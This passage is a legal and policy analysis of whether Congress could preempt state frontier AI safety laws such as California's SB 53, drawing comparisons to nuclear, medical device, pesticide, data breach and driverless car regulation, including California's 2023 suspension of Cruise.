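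Congress has granted immunity before, in a 2005 statute that blocks many lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. The Second Circuit upheld the statute in *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), partly because it imposed no affirmative duty on any branch of state government. *Murphy* undercut that reasoning, but the statute still gives gun makers a defense, which meets the private-actor requirement. The statute is an imperfect precedent for a bare AI ban because gun makers need federal licenses and the statute preserves some claims based on violations of state law.

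### How firmly the cases support each side

The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can bar states from regulating private companies in a field with no federal rules. Alito's discussion of the airline statute is the best authority for a ban, but it is not a holding, because the Court was striking down a different law. Alito also described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, and a state could argue that a right with no federal constraints is a different kind of right.

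Similarly, he wrote of *Arizona*, the immigration case, that federal registration law gives noncitizens a right to be free from "any other registration requirements." That is a right not to be subject to state law, as Riggs's theory requires, but the word "other" assumes that a federal requirement exists.

*Isla Petroleum* supports the central point somewhat better, because Scalia accepted that Congress can impose a free market on the states if it does so clearly. His statement was also unnecessary to the decision, since Congress had not done so.

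Some of the reasons behind the anti-commandeering rule apply only weakly to a ban. The Court worries that states will take the blame for federal choices and pay for federal programs. California would spend nothing to comply with a ban on enforcing SB 53, and voters could tell fairly easily that Congress had blocked the law. The Court also wants to preserve a balance of power that protects individuals. The states have the better argument on that point, because a ten-year ban would remove state protections without adding federal ones.

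A court would probably uphold a clear ban as applied to frontier developers, particularly if Congress wrote it as an immunity. The legal authority for this is respectable but untested, and a majority that wanted to limit preemption without a federal standard could read the airline passage as covering only industries with a federal regulatory scheme. States would have a much better chance of keeping control over their own agencies' use of AI, but that would not protect SB 53.

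## The regulatory vacuum argument in court and in policy

If Congress barred states from regulating frontier AI and set no rules of its own, no government in the United States would have safety rules aimed at frontier AI. Opponents can object to this vacuum even if the Constitution permits the ban. In court, they can argue that Congress probably did not intend a vacuum, so a judge should read an unclear statute narrowly. In a debate over a bill, they can argue that a vacuum is bad policy, even if the text would clearly create one.

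### Reading a statute so that victims keep a remedy

In November 1974, plutonium from a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, and spread to her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident days later, and her father sued under Oklahoma law. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that the punitive award amounted to state safety regulation. The argument was serious because the Supreme Court had held in *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety.

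The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against Kerr-McGee in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). Congress had given radiation victims no federal remedy, and Justice White, writing for the majority, doubted that it would "without comment, remove all means of judicial recourse." He put more weight on a 1957 statute that capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, because its drafters had assumed that state injury law would apply. White admitted that exclusive federal safety regulation fits awkwardly with state damages, but thought Congress had chosen to tolerate the tension. Justice Blackmun objected in dissent that Congress had excluded the states from safety regulation because they lacked technical expertise, yet a jury could now punish a company for precautions that jurors found inadequate.

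The problem arose again with medical devices in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed, and she sued Medtronic, its manufacturer, in Florida. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the pacemaker had avoided premarket approval, a rigorous federal review, because it was substantially equivalent to an older device. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing device "requirements" that differ from federal ones, and Medtronic argued that any common-law claim imposes such a requirement. Four justices called this implausible because it would give an entire industry complete immunity from lawsuits over defective designs. Justice Breyer supplied the fifth vote for Lohr but did not join that part of the opinion, so the immunity argument did not have a majority.

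In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers said that Dow's weedkiller Strongarm had stunted their crops. The label recommended it wherever peanuts grow, but the EPA had stopped checking whether pesticides work, so no official had reviewed that advice. Seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal pesticide statute lets states enforce labeling duties equivalent to the federal ones. Justice Stevens relied mainly on the statute's text, which bars only state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. He added, citing *Silkwood*, that Congress would have been clearer if it had meant to take away "a long available form of compensation." The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the Texas duties were equivalent.

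### When the Court accepts the loss of a remedy

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result from *Lohr* under the same statute in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst when a doctor inflated it in a New York man's artery. This device had received premarket approval. According to Insurance Journal (2008), eight justices held that the statute barred state-law claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of such devices. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting alone, invoked the passage from *Silkwood* about judicial recourse. Justice Scalia replied that the preemption clause, by its terms, removed these lawsuits.

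The Congressional Research Service (2012) notes that, after *Riegel*, patients can still bring state claims based on a violation of federal device rules, although lower courts have disagreed about which claims qualify.

In *Durnell*, the 2026 Roundup case, the U.S. Supreme Court called *Riegel* "dispositive." It distinguished *Bates*, reasoning that the EPA reviews whether a pesticide is safe but not whether it works. Justice Jackson objected that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy for serious harm. The majority answered that people with new safety evidence can petition the EPA to change a label and can challenge its response in court, but neither step would compensate Durnell.

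The Court seems more willing to accept the loss of a remedy when a federal agency has examined the danger. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's safety, and the EPA had repeatedly considered whether Roundup's active ingredient causes cancer. Under a bare ban on state AI laws, no agency would have reviewed a model or its developer's precautions. That would give a judge a good reason to read unclear wording in the ban narrowly.

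That would probably help an injured person more than it would help California. If Congress barred states from imposing any "requirement" on AI models, the family of the patient who died in the hospital example could sue the developer for negligence and argue, as in *Silkwood*, that Congress would not silently abolish an old remedy. California's claim for a penalty under SB 53 would not compensate anyone, rests on a law less than a year old, and concerns a reporting duty that is plainly a requirement. *Silkwood* itself left nuclear safety rules solely to the federal government, so Oklahoma could award damages but could not write a safety code for the plant. If Congress named incident-reporting laws in the ban, a judge would have no unclear wording to interpret.

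### Nash's account of null preemption

The policy objection applies even when the wording is clear. *Null Preemption* (Nash, 2010) develops it from a dispute over greenhouse gases from car tailpipes. The EPA refused to let states limit these emissions, while arguing that it had no power to set federal limits and would not set them even if it had the power. The Supreme Court rejected the EPA's arguments in 2007, but two years later the agency still had not acted.

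Nash distinguishes several settings in which null preemption can arise and is especially wary of agencies that create it by the "back door." Nash thinks that even people who generally accept preemption by agencies should want Congress to limit this use of it, and that courts should be skeptical when an agency claims this power without evidence that Congress intended it.

The objection rests on a state's sovereign responsibility to protect its citizens. When federal officials block a state rule without replacing it, the state usually has a reason for regulating, and the two governments disagree about whether the rule is worthwhile. Nash would let the federal view prevail only in rare cases, such as when a state's rule imposes costs on other states and the costs of a national rule would exceed its benefits.

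An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a state rule saves residents $10 million a year and costs them $2 million, but costs people in other states $30 million. The state's voters gain $8 million, so they support the rule, while the country loses $22 million. If a national version would also do more harm than good, the best outcome is no rule anywhere, which Congress can guarantee only by stopping states from adopting one. If a national version would be worthwhile, Congress should enact it. If all the costs fell within the state, its voters could decide whether to bear them.

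The frontier AI laws partly meet the first condition, since New York and Illinois impose most of the cost on companies based elsewhere. But the benefits also cross state lines. If a report to California helps officials contain a stolen model, people in Texas are safer too, though they didn't pay for California's reporting office. States might therefore regulate too little, because each ignores the benefits to other states. The second condition requires evidence that the costs of national safety rules would exceed their benefits, and differences among state rules do not establish that.

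Nash's example is current again. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, mainly because it now says the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate them in response to climate change. Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* (2026) predicts that states will try to fill the void. In Inside EPA's *Former Officials Doubt EPA Can Preserve Preemption Without GHG Finding* (2025), two former Biden administration officials argued that courts would not let the agency disclaim authority to regulate these gases and still use the Act to block state vehicle programs.

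The FCC faced much the same problem over broadband. The administration can avoid it in at least one case. Its lawsuit against California's clean car rules relies on a different statute, which governs fuel economy, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath*.

### The case for accepting a gap

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws usually begin with the number of those laws. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) cites a July 2025 count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that found 38 states had passed about 100 AI measures. That May, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two prominent supporters of preemption, titled an article "1,000 AI Bills." These figures suggest that roughly one bill in ten became law, though the counts may not cover the same measures and some legislatures had not finished their sessions.

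Neither figure measures the burden on frontier developers. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and their governors signed them after July 2025. State AI laws cover many other subjects. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025) lists an Illinois law on discriminatory hiring software and a New Hampshire law that stops state agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public. A company training a frontier model might have to comply with some of these laws, for example as an employer, but many would not affect how it trains or secures the model.

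Some evidence suggests that differing state laws cost companies money. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, points out that Colorado and Utah required different disclosures, so a company operating in both needed a separate process for each. A large company can absorb that cost more easily than a start-up. Haykel, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group critical of the moratorium, also accepts that preemption could spare small firms high compliance costs and reduce legal uncertainty. The Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* (2025) warns of "an impossible maze of contradictory requirements."

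O'Donoghue knew of no two state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neither O'Donoghue nor the Reason Foundation estimates the burden in dollars, so it is hard to compare with the benefits a moratorium would give up. The argument about small firms applies better to disclosure rules for ordinary AI products than to SB 53, which mostly spares those firms.

Supporters also object to letting the strictest state govern people who cannot vote there. This is a reasonable complaint about democratic accountability, but Congress could meet it by adopting a single federal standard, whether strict or lenient. To justify leaving a gap, supporters also have to show that having no federal standard would be better than having any standard Congress is likely to write.

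Opponents of a federal AI law could borrow an argument from Justice Thomas's concurrence in *Durnell*, where he wrote that federal pesticide approval keeps out companies too small to pay for the required studies. A federal licensing system for AI could similarly protect the largest developers from competition, and it could be harder to escape than one state's rule. Congress could also decide that it does not yet know enough to write a good rule. These concerns are valid, but they apply mainly to licensing. Requiring a few large companies to report serious incidents to the federal government would do little to keep small companies out, and it would help Congress learn what other rules it needs.

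The Institute for Law & AI notes that deregulatory preemption is not inherently bad, citing airline deregulation, which Congress expected to benefit passengers through competition. That reasoning applies poorly to catastrophic risk, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have been customers of the company that trained the model, and so could not have switched to a competitor as a passenger who dislikes a fare can.

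### Whether general law would fill the gap

A moratorium can leave AI companies subject to some state law. The Reason Foundation reads the 2025 House ban's exception for general laws as an attempt to protect ordinary injury, civil rights and consumer law. The foundation mentions *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which the Ninth Circuit let parents sue the company behind Snapchat over an app design that allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The American Innovators Network similarly argues that states could still regulate what AI does, but not how companies design it.

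It is uncertain how much protection this would leave. Haykel thinks the ban might have voided part of a Texas privacy law that lets people opt out of automated profiling, although that law covers personal data generally. A law firm's note, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025), predicts that attorneys general will keep using their consumer protection statutes regardless. But Tech Policy Press' *Do We Need a NIST for the States* warns that some have only a handful of lawyers and might drop even cases that the moratorium allowed, because the companies could afford to fight over its meaning.

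Injury lawsuits are also a poor substitute for safety rules when the harm could be very large. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue might be unable to pay for the billion-dollar disasters that SB 53 addresses. The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies feared that accident claims would bankrupt them. In the 1957 statute at issue in *Silkwood*, Congress let regulators require up to $60 million in private coverage, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Congress has not created a comparable compensation system for AI.

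A lawsuit also usually comes after someone has been hurt, and the victim has to trace the injury to a particular developer. The state laws require developers to describe their precautions beforehand and to report some dangerous events before they become disasters. General injury law imposes neither duty, so a regulatory gap would deprive officials of information as well as victims of protection.

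### Opposition from left and right

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, accepts that preemption can be appropriate, but says well-designed preemption is narrow and often comes with strong federal rules. O'Donoghue notes that even the tobacco industry, when it asked Congress to block state smoking rules in 1965, realized it would have to accept federal warning labels. O'Donoghue also cites a poll in which 73 percent of voters wanted both states and the federal government to regulate AI. That suggests a regulatory gap would be unpopular, though it does not show whether voters want both governments to regulate the same developer's safety practices.

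Some conservatives object for similar reasons. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, written for the Heritage Foundation, is mainly concerned about children and workers, and complains that the moratorium would override state protections "with no federal safeguards to replace them." At least 12 states require parental consent or age checks for minors on social media, and the moratorium's broad definition of automated decision systems might have covered those laws. Cochrane also wants states to keep experimenting, and praises Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House provision.

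But Cochrane would not necessarily defend SB 53. The same article criticizes "European-style" regulation in California and Colorado, and suggests that Congress use narrow preemption against bills that would impose those states' approach on the rest of the country. It appeared before California enacted SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to the small developers Cochrane worries about. Even so, if Congress followed that suggestion without adopting federal safety rules, Tennessee could keep protecting musicians from voice cloning while California could lose its right to be told about a theft of model weights that led to a death.

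## Data breach notification: two decades of state law without a federal statute

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws warn that state rules will multiply if Congress waits. That is what happened with data breaches. A breach notification law requires an organization that loses people's personal information, such as Social Security or credit card numbers, to tell those people. California passed the first such law in 2002, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. Congress has repeatedly considered a national standard since 2005 but has passed rules only for particular sectors.

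### From one state to fifty

Joe Simitian, one of the legislators behind California's breach notification law, later credited its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures." The law took effect in July 2003, and no other state had a similar one in force until 2005. In February of that year, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals had obtained its records. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required notice. After officials in other states protested, it wrote to people across the country, and the total eventually reached about 163,000.

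Other states then moved quickly. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, count eight states whose laws took effect in 2005 and nineteen more in 2006. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law. The paper cites older research finding that legislators pass a bill more easily once other states have tried it. New York and Illinois similarly borrowed much of SB 53.

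The breach laws have the same basic requirements but differ in detail. Some require notice whenever an outsider has probably acquired the data, while others require it only if harm is likely. When Romanosky and colleagues compared the laws, the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida. A company's duties depend on where the affected people live, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data must notify them as California's law requires.

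States have enforced these laws against large companies. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not disclose the breach for about a year. In 2018 it agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all fifty states and the District of Columbia.

### The bills Congress did not pass

Most people involved in the federal debate agreed that companies should notify victims. They disagreed about what should happen to the state laws.

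The *Notification of Risk to Personal Data Act*, a 2005 U.S. Senate bill, would have required notice only when a breach posed a significant risk of identity theft. If it had preempted stricter state laws, that standard would have let companies stop telling Californians about breaches the companies considered less serious. The same year, 44 state attorneys general asked Congress not to preempt state breach laws. According to Courthouse News, they wrote that preemption interferes with the states' role as "laboratories of innovation."

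The dispute was much the same ten years later. H.R. 1770, the House's Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015, would have required companies to take reasonable security measures and to notify people of breaches unless there was no reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm. It would have barred states from setting their own rules on either subject. The law firm King & Spalding described the House proposal as replacing a "patchwork" with a single national standard, and reported that 47 attorneys general objected to possible preemption.

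H.R. 1770 would have let state attorneys general sue under the federal standard but barred them from enforcing stricter state rules. Massachusetts regulations, for example, require companies to keep a written security program and encrypt personal information on laptops, whereas the bill required only reasonable security measures. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office told Congress that the bill would set a vague standard and significantly weaken protection for the state's consumers (*AG Healey Calls on Congress to Preserve States' Authority*). A House committee approved the bill, but it never reached a floor vote.

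Other bills tried to avoid the problem. In October 2017, weeks after the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach that affected about 147 million people, members of Congress introduced H.R. 4081. Its sponsors presented it as a floor that would displace only weaker state laws, and it too let attorneys general help enforce it. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have displaced many state privacy laws but expressly preserved breach notification laws, as Kesari (2024) points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* Neither bill became law.

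No court appears to have held that these failed bills preempted a state breach law. Congress's inaction does not preempt state law, and the bills are also poor evidence that Congress wanted companies left alone, since their sponsors wanted to require notification. The sponsors also wrote clauses to preempt state law, which would have been unnecessary if Congress's inaction had already preempted it.

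### The sector rules that did pass

Congress had more success with individual industries. In 2009 it passed a health technology statute under which the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a breach notification rule for health data. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must notify patients without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering a breach. They must also report breaches to the department and tell the news media if a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state.

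The rule displaces only "contrary" state law, a term it defines much as courts define conflict preemption. A stricter state deadline is usually not contrary. California, for example, gives licensed hospitals and clinics 15 business days to notify patients, and a hospital that meets that deadline normally meets the federal one as well. The federal rule therefore works largely as a minimum standard that states can exceed.

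The federal law closest in purpose to SB 53 is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Kesari describes it as mainly a national security law, unlike the state breach laws, which protect consumers. The act provides for critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents to federal officials within 72 hours. New York and Illinois chose the same deadline for reporting AI incidents.

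### Whether the laws reduce identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues carried out the best-known test of whether breach notification laws reduce identity theft. They obtained identity theft complaints to the FTC from every state for 2002 to 2009 and grouped them into six-month periods. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare how complaints changed in states with and without a law, while controlling for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. In the published article, they reported that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

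The estimate changed as the researchers added data and revised their methods. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported that an early version covering 2002 to 2007 found a reduction of only 2 percent. A later draft put the reduction at 5.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 1.7 to 9.8). In that draft, states with stricter laws did no better than the others, and the effect seemed to fade after about a year.

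The data also have limits. Many victims never complain to the FTC, and in one survey 56 percent did not know how thieves had obtained their information. A new law might make people more aware of identity theft and so increase complaints, which would hide some of its benefit. Romanosky and colleagues tried to control for this by counting newspaper articles on identity theft in each state, and the result held.

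A reduction of this size is plausible because many people do little with the notices. Fewer than 10 percent of the people ChoicePoint notified signed up for free credit monitoring. Later research casts doubt on whether the laws help by giving companies a reason to improve security. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted these laws, and no decrease in misuse of the data over the longer term.

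Kesari studied individual provisions instead of treating all the laws alike. Kesari used FTC complaints through 2020 to compare each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend beforehand. Requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced identity theft reports by about 10 percent, as did extending the laws to encrypted data. The basic duty to notify consumers had a much smaller effect. Reports rose by about 5 percent where states made companies disclose even low-risk breaches. Kesari suggests that an exception for such breaches may help because a company has to investigate a breach before claiming the exception, and may improve its security in the process.

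These estimates depend on the method. Kesari acknowledges that a 2016 study by Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite for both encryption and low-risk breaches. Another study, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), calls the effectiveness of breach laws "far from settled." The result on regulators is somewhat firmer, since Sullivan and Maniff also found an association with less identity theft.

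Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that inconsistent state standards may explain the laws' failure, and that a federal law might work better. Kesari disagrees, because every state already requires basic notice, so a federal law that copied the requirement would add little, and a federal ceiling could stop states from finding provisions that work better. Kesari therefore favors a federal floor. Kesari's position is stronger on the present evidence, though it gives little weight to whatever companies would save under a single law.

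### The cost of fifty laws

Nobody seems to have measured those savings well. Romanosky and colleagues mention the burden of complying with multiple and perhaps conflicting laws, and Kesari describes the same complaint, but neither quantifies it. The retailer TJX reported that a breach it disclosed in 2007, involving more than 47 million customer records, cost it $178 million. Most of that cost was not due to the number of state laws, because a single federal law would also have required TJX to investigate and notify its customers.

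The extra cost comes from sorting victims by state, checking each state's trigger and deadline, and writing different letters. Some of the requirements conflict directly. California requires a notice to describe what happened, while Massachusetts forbids a notice to its residents from describing the nature of the breach. A company cannot satisfy both states with one letter, but it can send a different version to each state's residents.

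### The privacy bill of 2026

House Republicans released the latest attempt at a national privacy standard, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), on April 22, 2026. It would bar any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*. The forum notes that courts would still have to decide, law by law, which state provisions the clause displaces.

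The bill requires reasonable data security, so state security rules like those in Massachusetts would be clear candidates for preemption. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns in *The SECURE Data Act* that the clause could also displace many state-law claims over data breaches. A company might argue that a notification duty "relates to" data security too, and the argument would be strong unless the final text exempted breach laws, as the 2022 bill did.

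The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) asked Congress instead to set minimum standards that states could exceed. It objected that the bill would not require companies to assess the risks of how they use personal data, and would prevent states from requiring such assessments. The agency would also lose its enforcement role, because only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the federal law. Supporters at a House hearing in June promoted the bill as an American alternative to Europe's rules (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). Fitzgerald (2026), the deputy director of EPIC, testified that weak rules with broad preemption would be "worse than no federal data privacy law at all."

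Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that experts gave the midterm elections and other priorities as reasons to doubt it would pass this year.

### What carries over to AI incident reports

The breach laws show how long a state system can last while Congress debates a replacement. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress is most likely to act after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are deeply entrenched. That period was probably 2005 and 2006 for breach notification. By 2015, nearly every state had a law to defend. Only three states have frontier safety laws, so Congress would have fewer duties to displace or reconcile than it did for breach notification.

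Kesari's results offer some support for sending incident reports to state officials, as SB 53 does, instead of relying on the public to react. They also give a reason to be careful about requiring reports of every minor event. But it would be hard to test whether AI incident reports work in the same way. Researchers could study breach laws because thousands of organizations had breaches and states adopted laws at different times. There are only a few frontier developers, serious incidents should be rare, and the same companies will soon be subject to all three state laws, so there may be no useful comparison group.

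The largest difference is what connects a company to a state. A breach law protects its own state's residents, so a company can sort the people affected by address and follow each state's rules for that group. A developer trains a frontier model once for everyone. If thieves steal the weights and someone dies as a result, California, New York and Illinois could all require a report on the same theft, even if the victim lived in Texas. Fu and Phillips-Robins consider model development a national market for similar reasons, and they see incident reporting as a natural place for federal rules to begin.

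For now the overlap causes developers little trouble, because they can send much the same report to three offices. Contradictory rules about the model itself would be a bigger problem, since producing a separate model for Massachusetts is much harder than writing a separate letter.

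## Driverless cars and drones: federal control of design, state control of use

Carmakers sell the same cars in every state, much as frontier developers sell access to the same AI models. Federal officials have set safety standards for car design since the 1960s, while states license drivers and write traffic laws. Congress could divide authority over AI in the same way, with federal officials regulating how developers build models and states regulating how people use them. Driverless cars make that division harder to apply, because their software is both part of the vehicle, which federal officials regulate, and the driver, which states license.

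### The vehicle safety statute

Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply and do not need prior approval. Under the preemption clause, 49 U.S.C. 30103(b), when a federal standard "is in effect," a state may have its own standard on the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one. If no federal standard covers that aspect, the clause does not preempt state law.

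The statute also preserves injury lawsuits by providing that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law" (FindLaw, *Relationship to other laws*). Honda won in *Geier* despite this provision, but the families in *Myrick* and *Williamson* could sue.

NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated system drives. Its standards cover equipment and physical performance, such as how quickly a car can stop. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same stopping distances. The agency explained that whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment is "an independent question," as quoted in Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The preemption clause would therefore not displace a state rule on when a robotaxi must brake for a school bus, because that rule would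 concern a different aspect of performance from the brake standard.

Whether NHTSA repeals a standard or exempts some vehicles from it could also affect what states may require. NHTSA has proposed exempting cars without manual controls from its windshield wiper standard. If it repealed the standard instead, states could clearly write their own. With an exemption, a manufacturer could argue that the federal standard is still in effect and that NHTSA deliberately left driverless cars out of it, so a state wiper requirement for those cars would be preempted because it is not identical to the federal standard. The state could answer that a standard is not in effect for vehicles it does not cover. Few states are likely to require wipers on driverless cars, but the same question could arise over a more important exemption.

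### California's suspension of Cruise

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads, and separate permission from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

On October 2, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown officials video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording. Later,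 a law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the full video but that connection problems had probably interrupted it in some meetings. The firm also found that nobody had told the officials about the dragging.

The federal statute did not bar California's suspension, because the state had withdrawn permission to operate on its roads and no federal standard covered how well driving software must perform. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. The week before the suspension, federal officials had opened an inquiry into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, but they did not penalize the company until 2024. That year Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

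California has weaker powers over AI developers. If a large developer misled the public about catastrophic risk, the attorney general could seek a fine under SB 53 but could not use the law to suspend the model.

The Cruise case also shows that design and use are hard to separate when software does the driving. The state regulated where Cruise could operate because it was concerned about the safety of a decision made by the software. A police officer can ticket the driver of an ordinary car and NHTSA can order the manufacturer to fix a defect, but with a robotaxi, both may be responding to the same code. In its September 2026 strategy, the Transportation Department recognizes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect (Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

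Emergency scenes raise the same difficulty. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers about driverless cars that blocked ambulances or drove into scenes where firefighters and police were working. A city could respond by closing a street to robotaxis, while NHTSA could require the software to recognize flares and flashing lights. A House bill described in Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026) would both set performance standards and create a federal process for keeping automated vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours.

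### The 2017 bills would have preempted first

The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. The bill would have barred any state law on the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles unless the law was identical to a federal standard. Under the existing statute, states may act until a federal standard is in effect. Under the bill, they would have had to wait for NHTSA to write a standard they could copy. NHTSA would have had two years to require safety assessments from manufacturers, but no firm deadline for most of the performance standards that might follow.

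The bill preserved state laws on licensing, registration, insurance and traffic, unless they unreasonably restricted a vehicle's design or performance. Cruise could have used that exception to challenge its suspension, by arguing that California was really objecting to how its software performed. The state would have had a good answer, because its second ground for the suspension was that Cruise had misled officials, which had nothing to do with the car's design.

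The Senate's version, the AV START Act, cleared the Commerce Committee in October 2017. It would have required manufacturers to file safety reports on nine subjects, including cybersecurity and how a vehicle behaves after a crash, and barred states from setting design or performance rules on those subjects. In March 2018 five Democratic senators objected that the bill could preempt state safety rules indefinitely, even if the federal government never set its own standards. Days later an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Trial lawyers also wanted assurance that companies could not force injured passengers into private arbitration. Supporters tried and failed to attach the measure to a spending bill at the end of 2018, and the House and Senate bills expired when that Congress ended.

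It is hard to say which objection mattered most, but the senators had identified the central weakness before the Tempe crash. Critics later found much the same weakness in the moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate bill was less extreme, since it would at least have required manufacturers to file reports.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a House bill, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, proposed a national framework for driverless trucks. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced a broader bill, a new SELF DRIVE Act. A 2021 version had failed, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

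Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require every manufacturer of an automated driving system to have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not present an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would write the safety case itself and would not need NHTSA's approval before selling the car. Once the manufacturer had a safety case, no state could prohibit it "in whole or in part" from making, selling or importing the system, or introducing it into interstate commerce. The bill gives NHTSA until September 30, 2027 to issue a safety standard requiring safety cases. If NHTSA missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress. The preemption clause would apply whether or not the standard was in effect.

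This would still leave a smaller gap than the 2017 bill, because the manufacturer's duty to have a safety case would not depend on NHTSA's rule either. But the duty might be hard to enforce. Sidley points out that the bill requires manufacturers to show that their systems respond "appropriately" to people on the road, while federal vehicle standards must use objective terms. If NHTSA and a manufacturer disagreed about whether a safety case was good enough, the state would already be unable to enforce its displaced ban.

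The bill expressly preserves state traffic, registration, insurance and general consumer protection laws, and it requires the safety case to explain how the system complies with state and local traffic law. But its list of preserved powers, unlike the 2017 bill's, does not mention licensing. Sidley suggests that states might still be able to revoke an existing operating license, because the ban covers making and selling vehicles, not driving them. Cruise might have replied that, because it did not sell its cars, it introduced them into commerce by putting them on the road. California's reading would probably have been the better one, but the bill's wording is open to dispute.

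States would clearly lose their power to require crash reports from manufacturers. Manufacturers would instead have at least 30 days to report serious crashes to a national database, which state agencies could consult. At the time of the Cruise crash, California required a report within 10 days. With 30 days, Cruise could have waited until November 1, a week after the DMV suspended it. State officials could still have learned of the crash from the police or the news, but they could not have penalized Cruise for failing to report it to them.

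A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against that draft, although she still expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). At a hearing in January, Brooks (2026), speaking for the Center for Auto Safety, had objected that some of the vehicle bills under discussion would cripple regulators' ability to respond to unproven technology.

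A narrower plan for trucks attracted far more support. The House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act 62 to 2 in May, as Peters, Fischer and Little report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The bill would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles and a human on board when they carry hazardous materials or mainly children. It would not automatically displace state law. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, federal trucking officials would use an existing procedure to review state rules stricter than federal ones. They could preempt such a rule if it had no safety benefit, was incompatible with a federal regulation or unreasonably burdened interstate commerce.

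Officials have rarely used that procedure. In 2018 they used it against California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision by deferring to their reading of the statute under *Chevron*. Since *Loper Bright*, they can no longer count on that deference. A trucking company could not use the procedure to sue a state directly.

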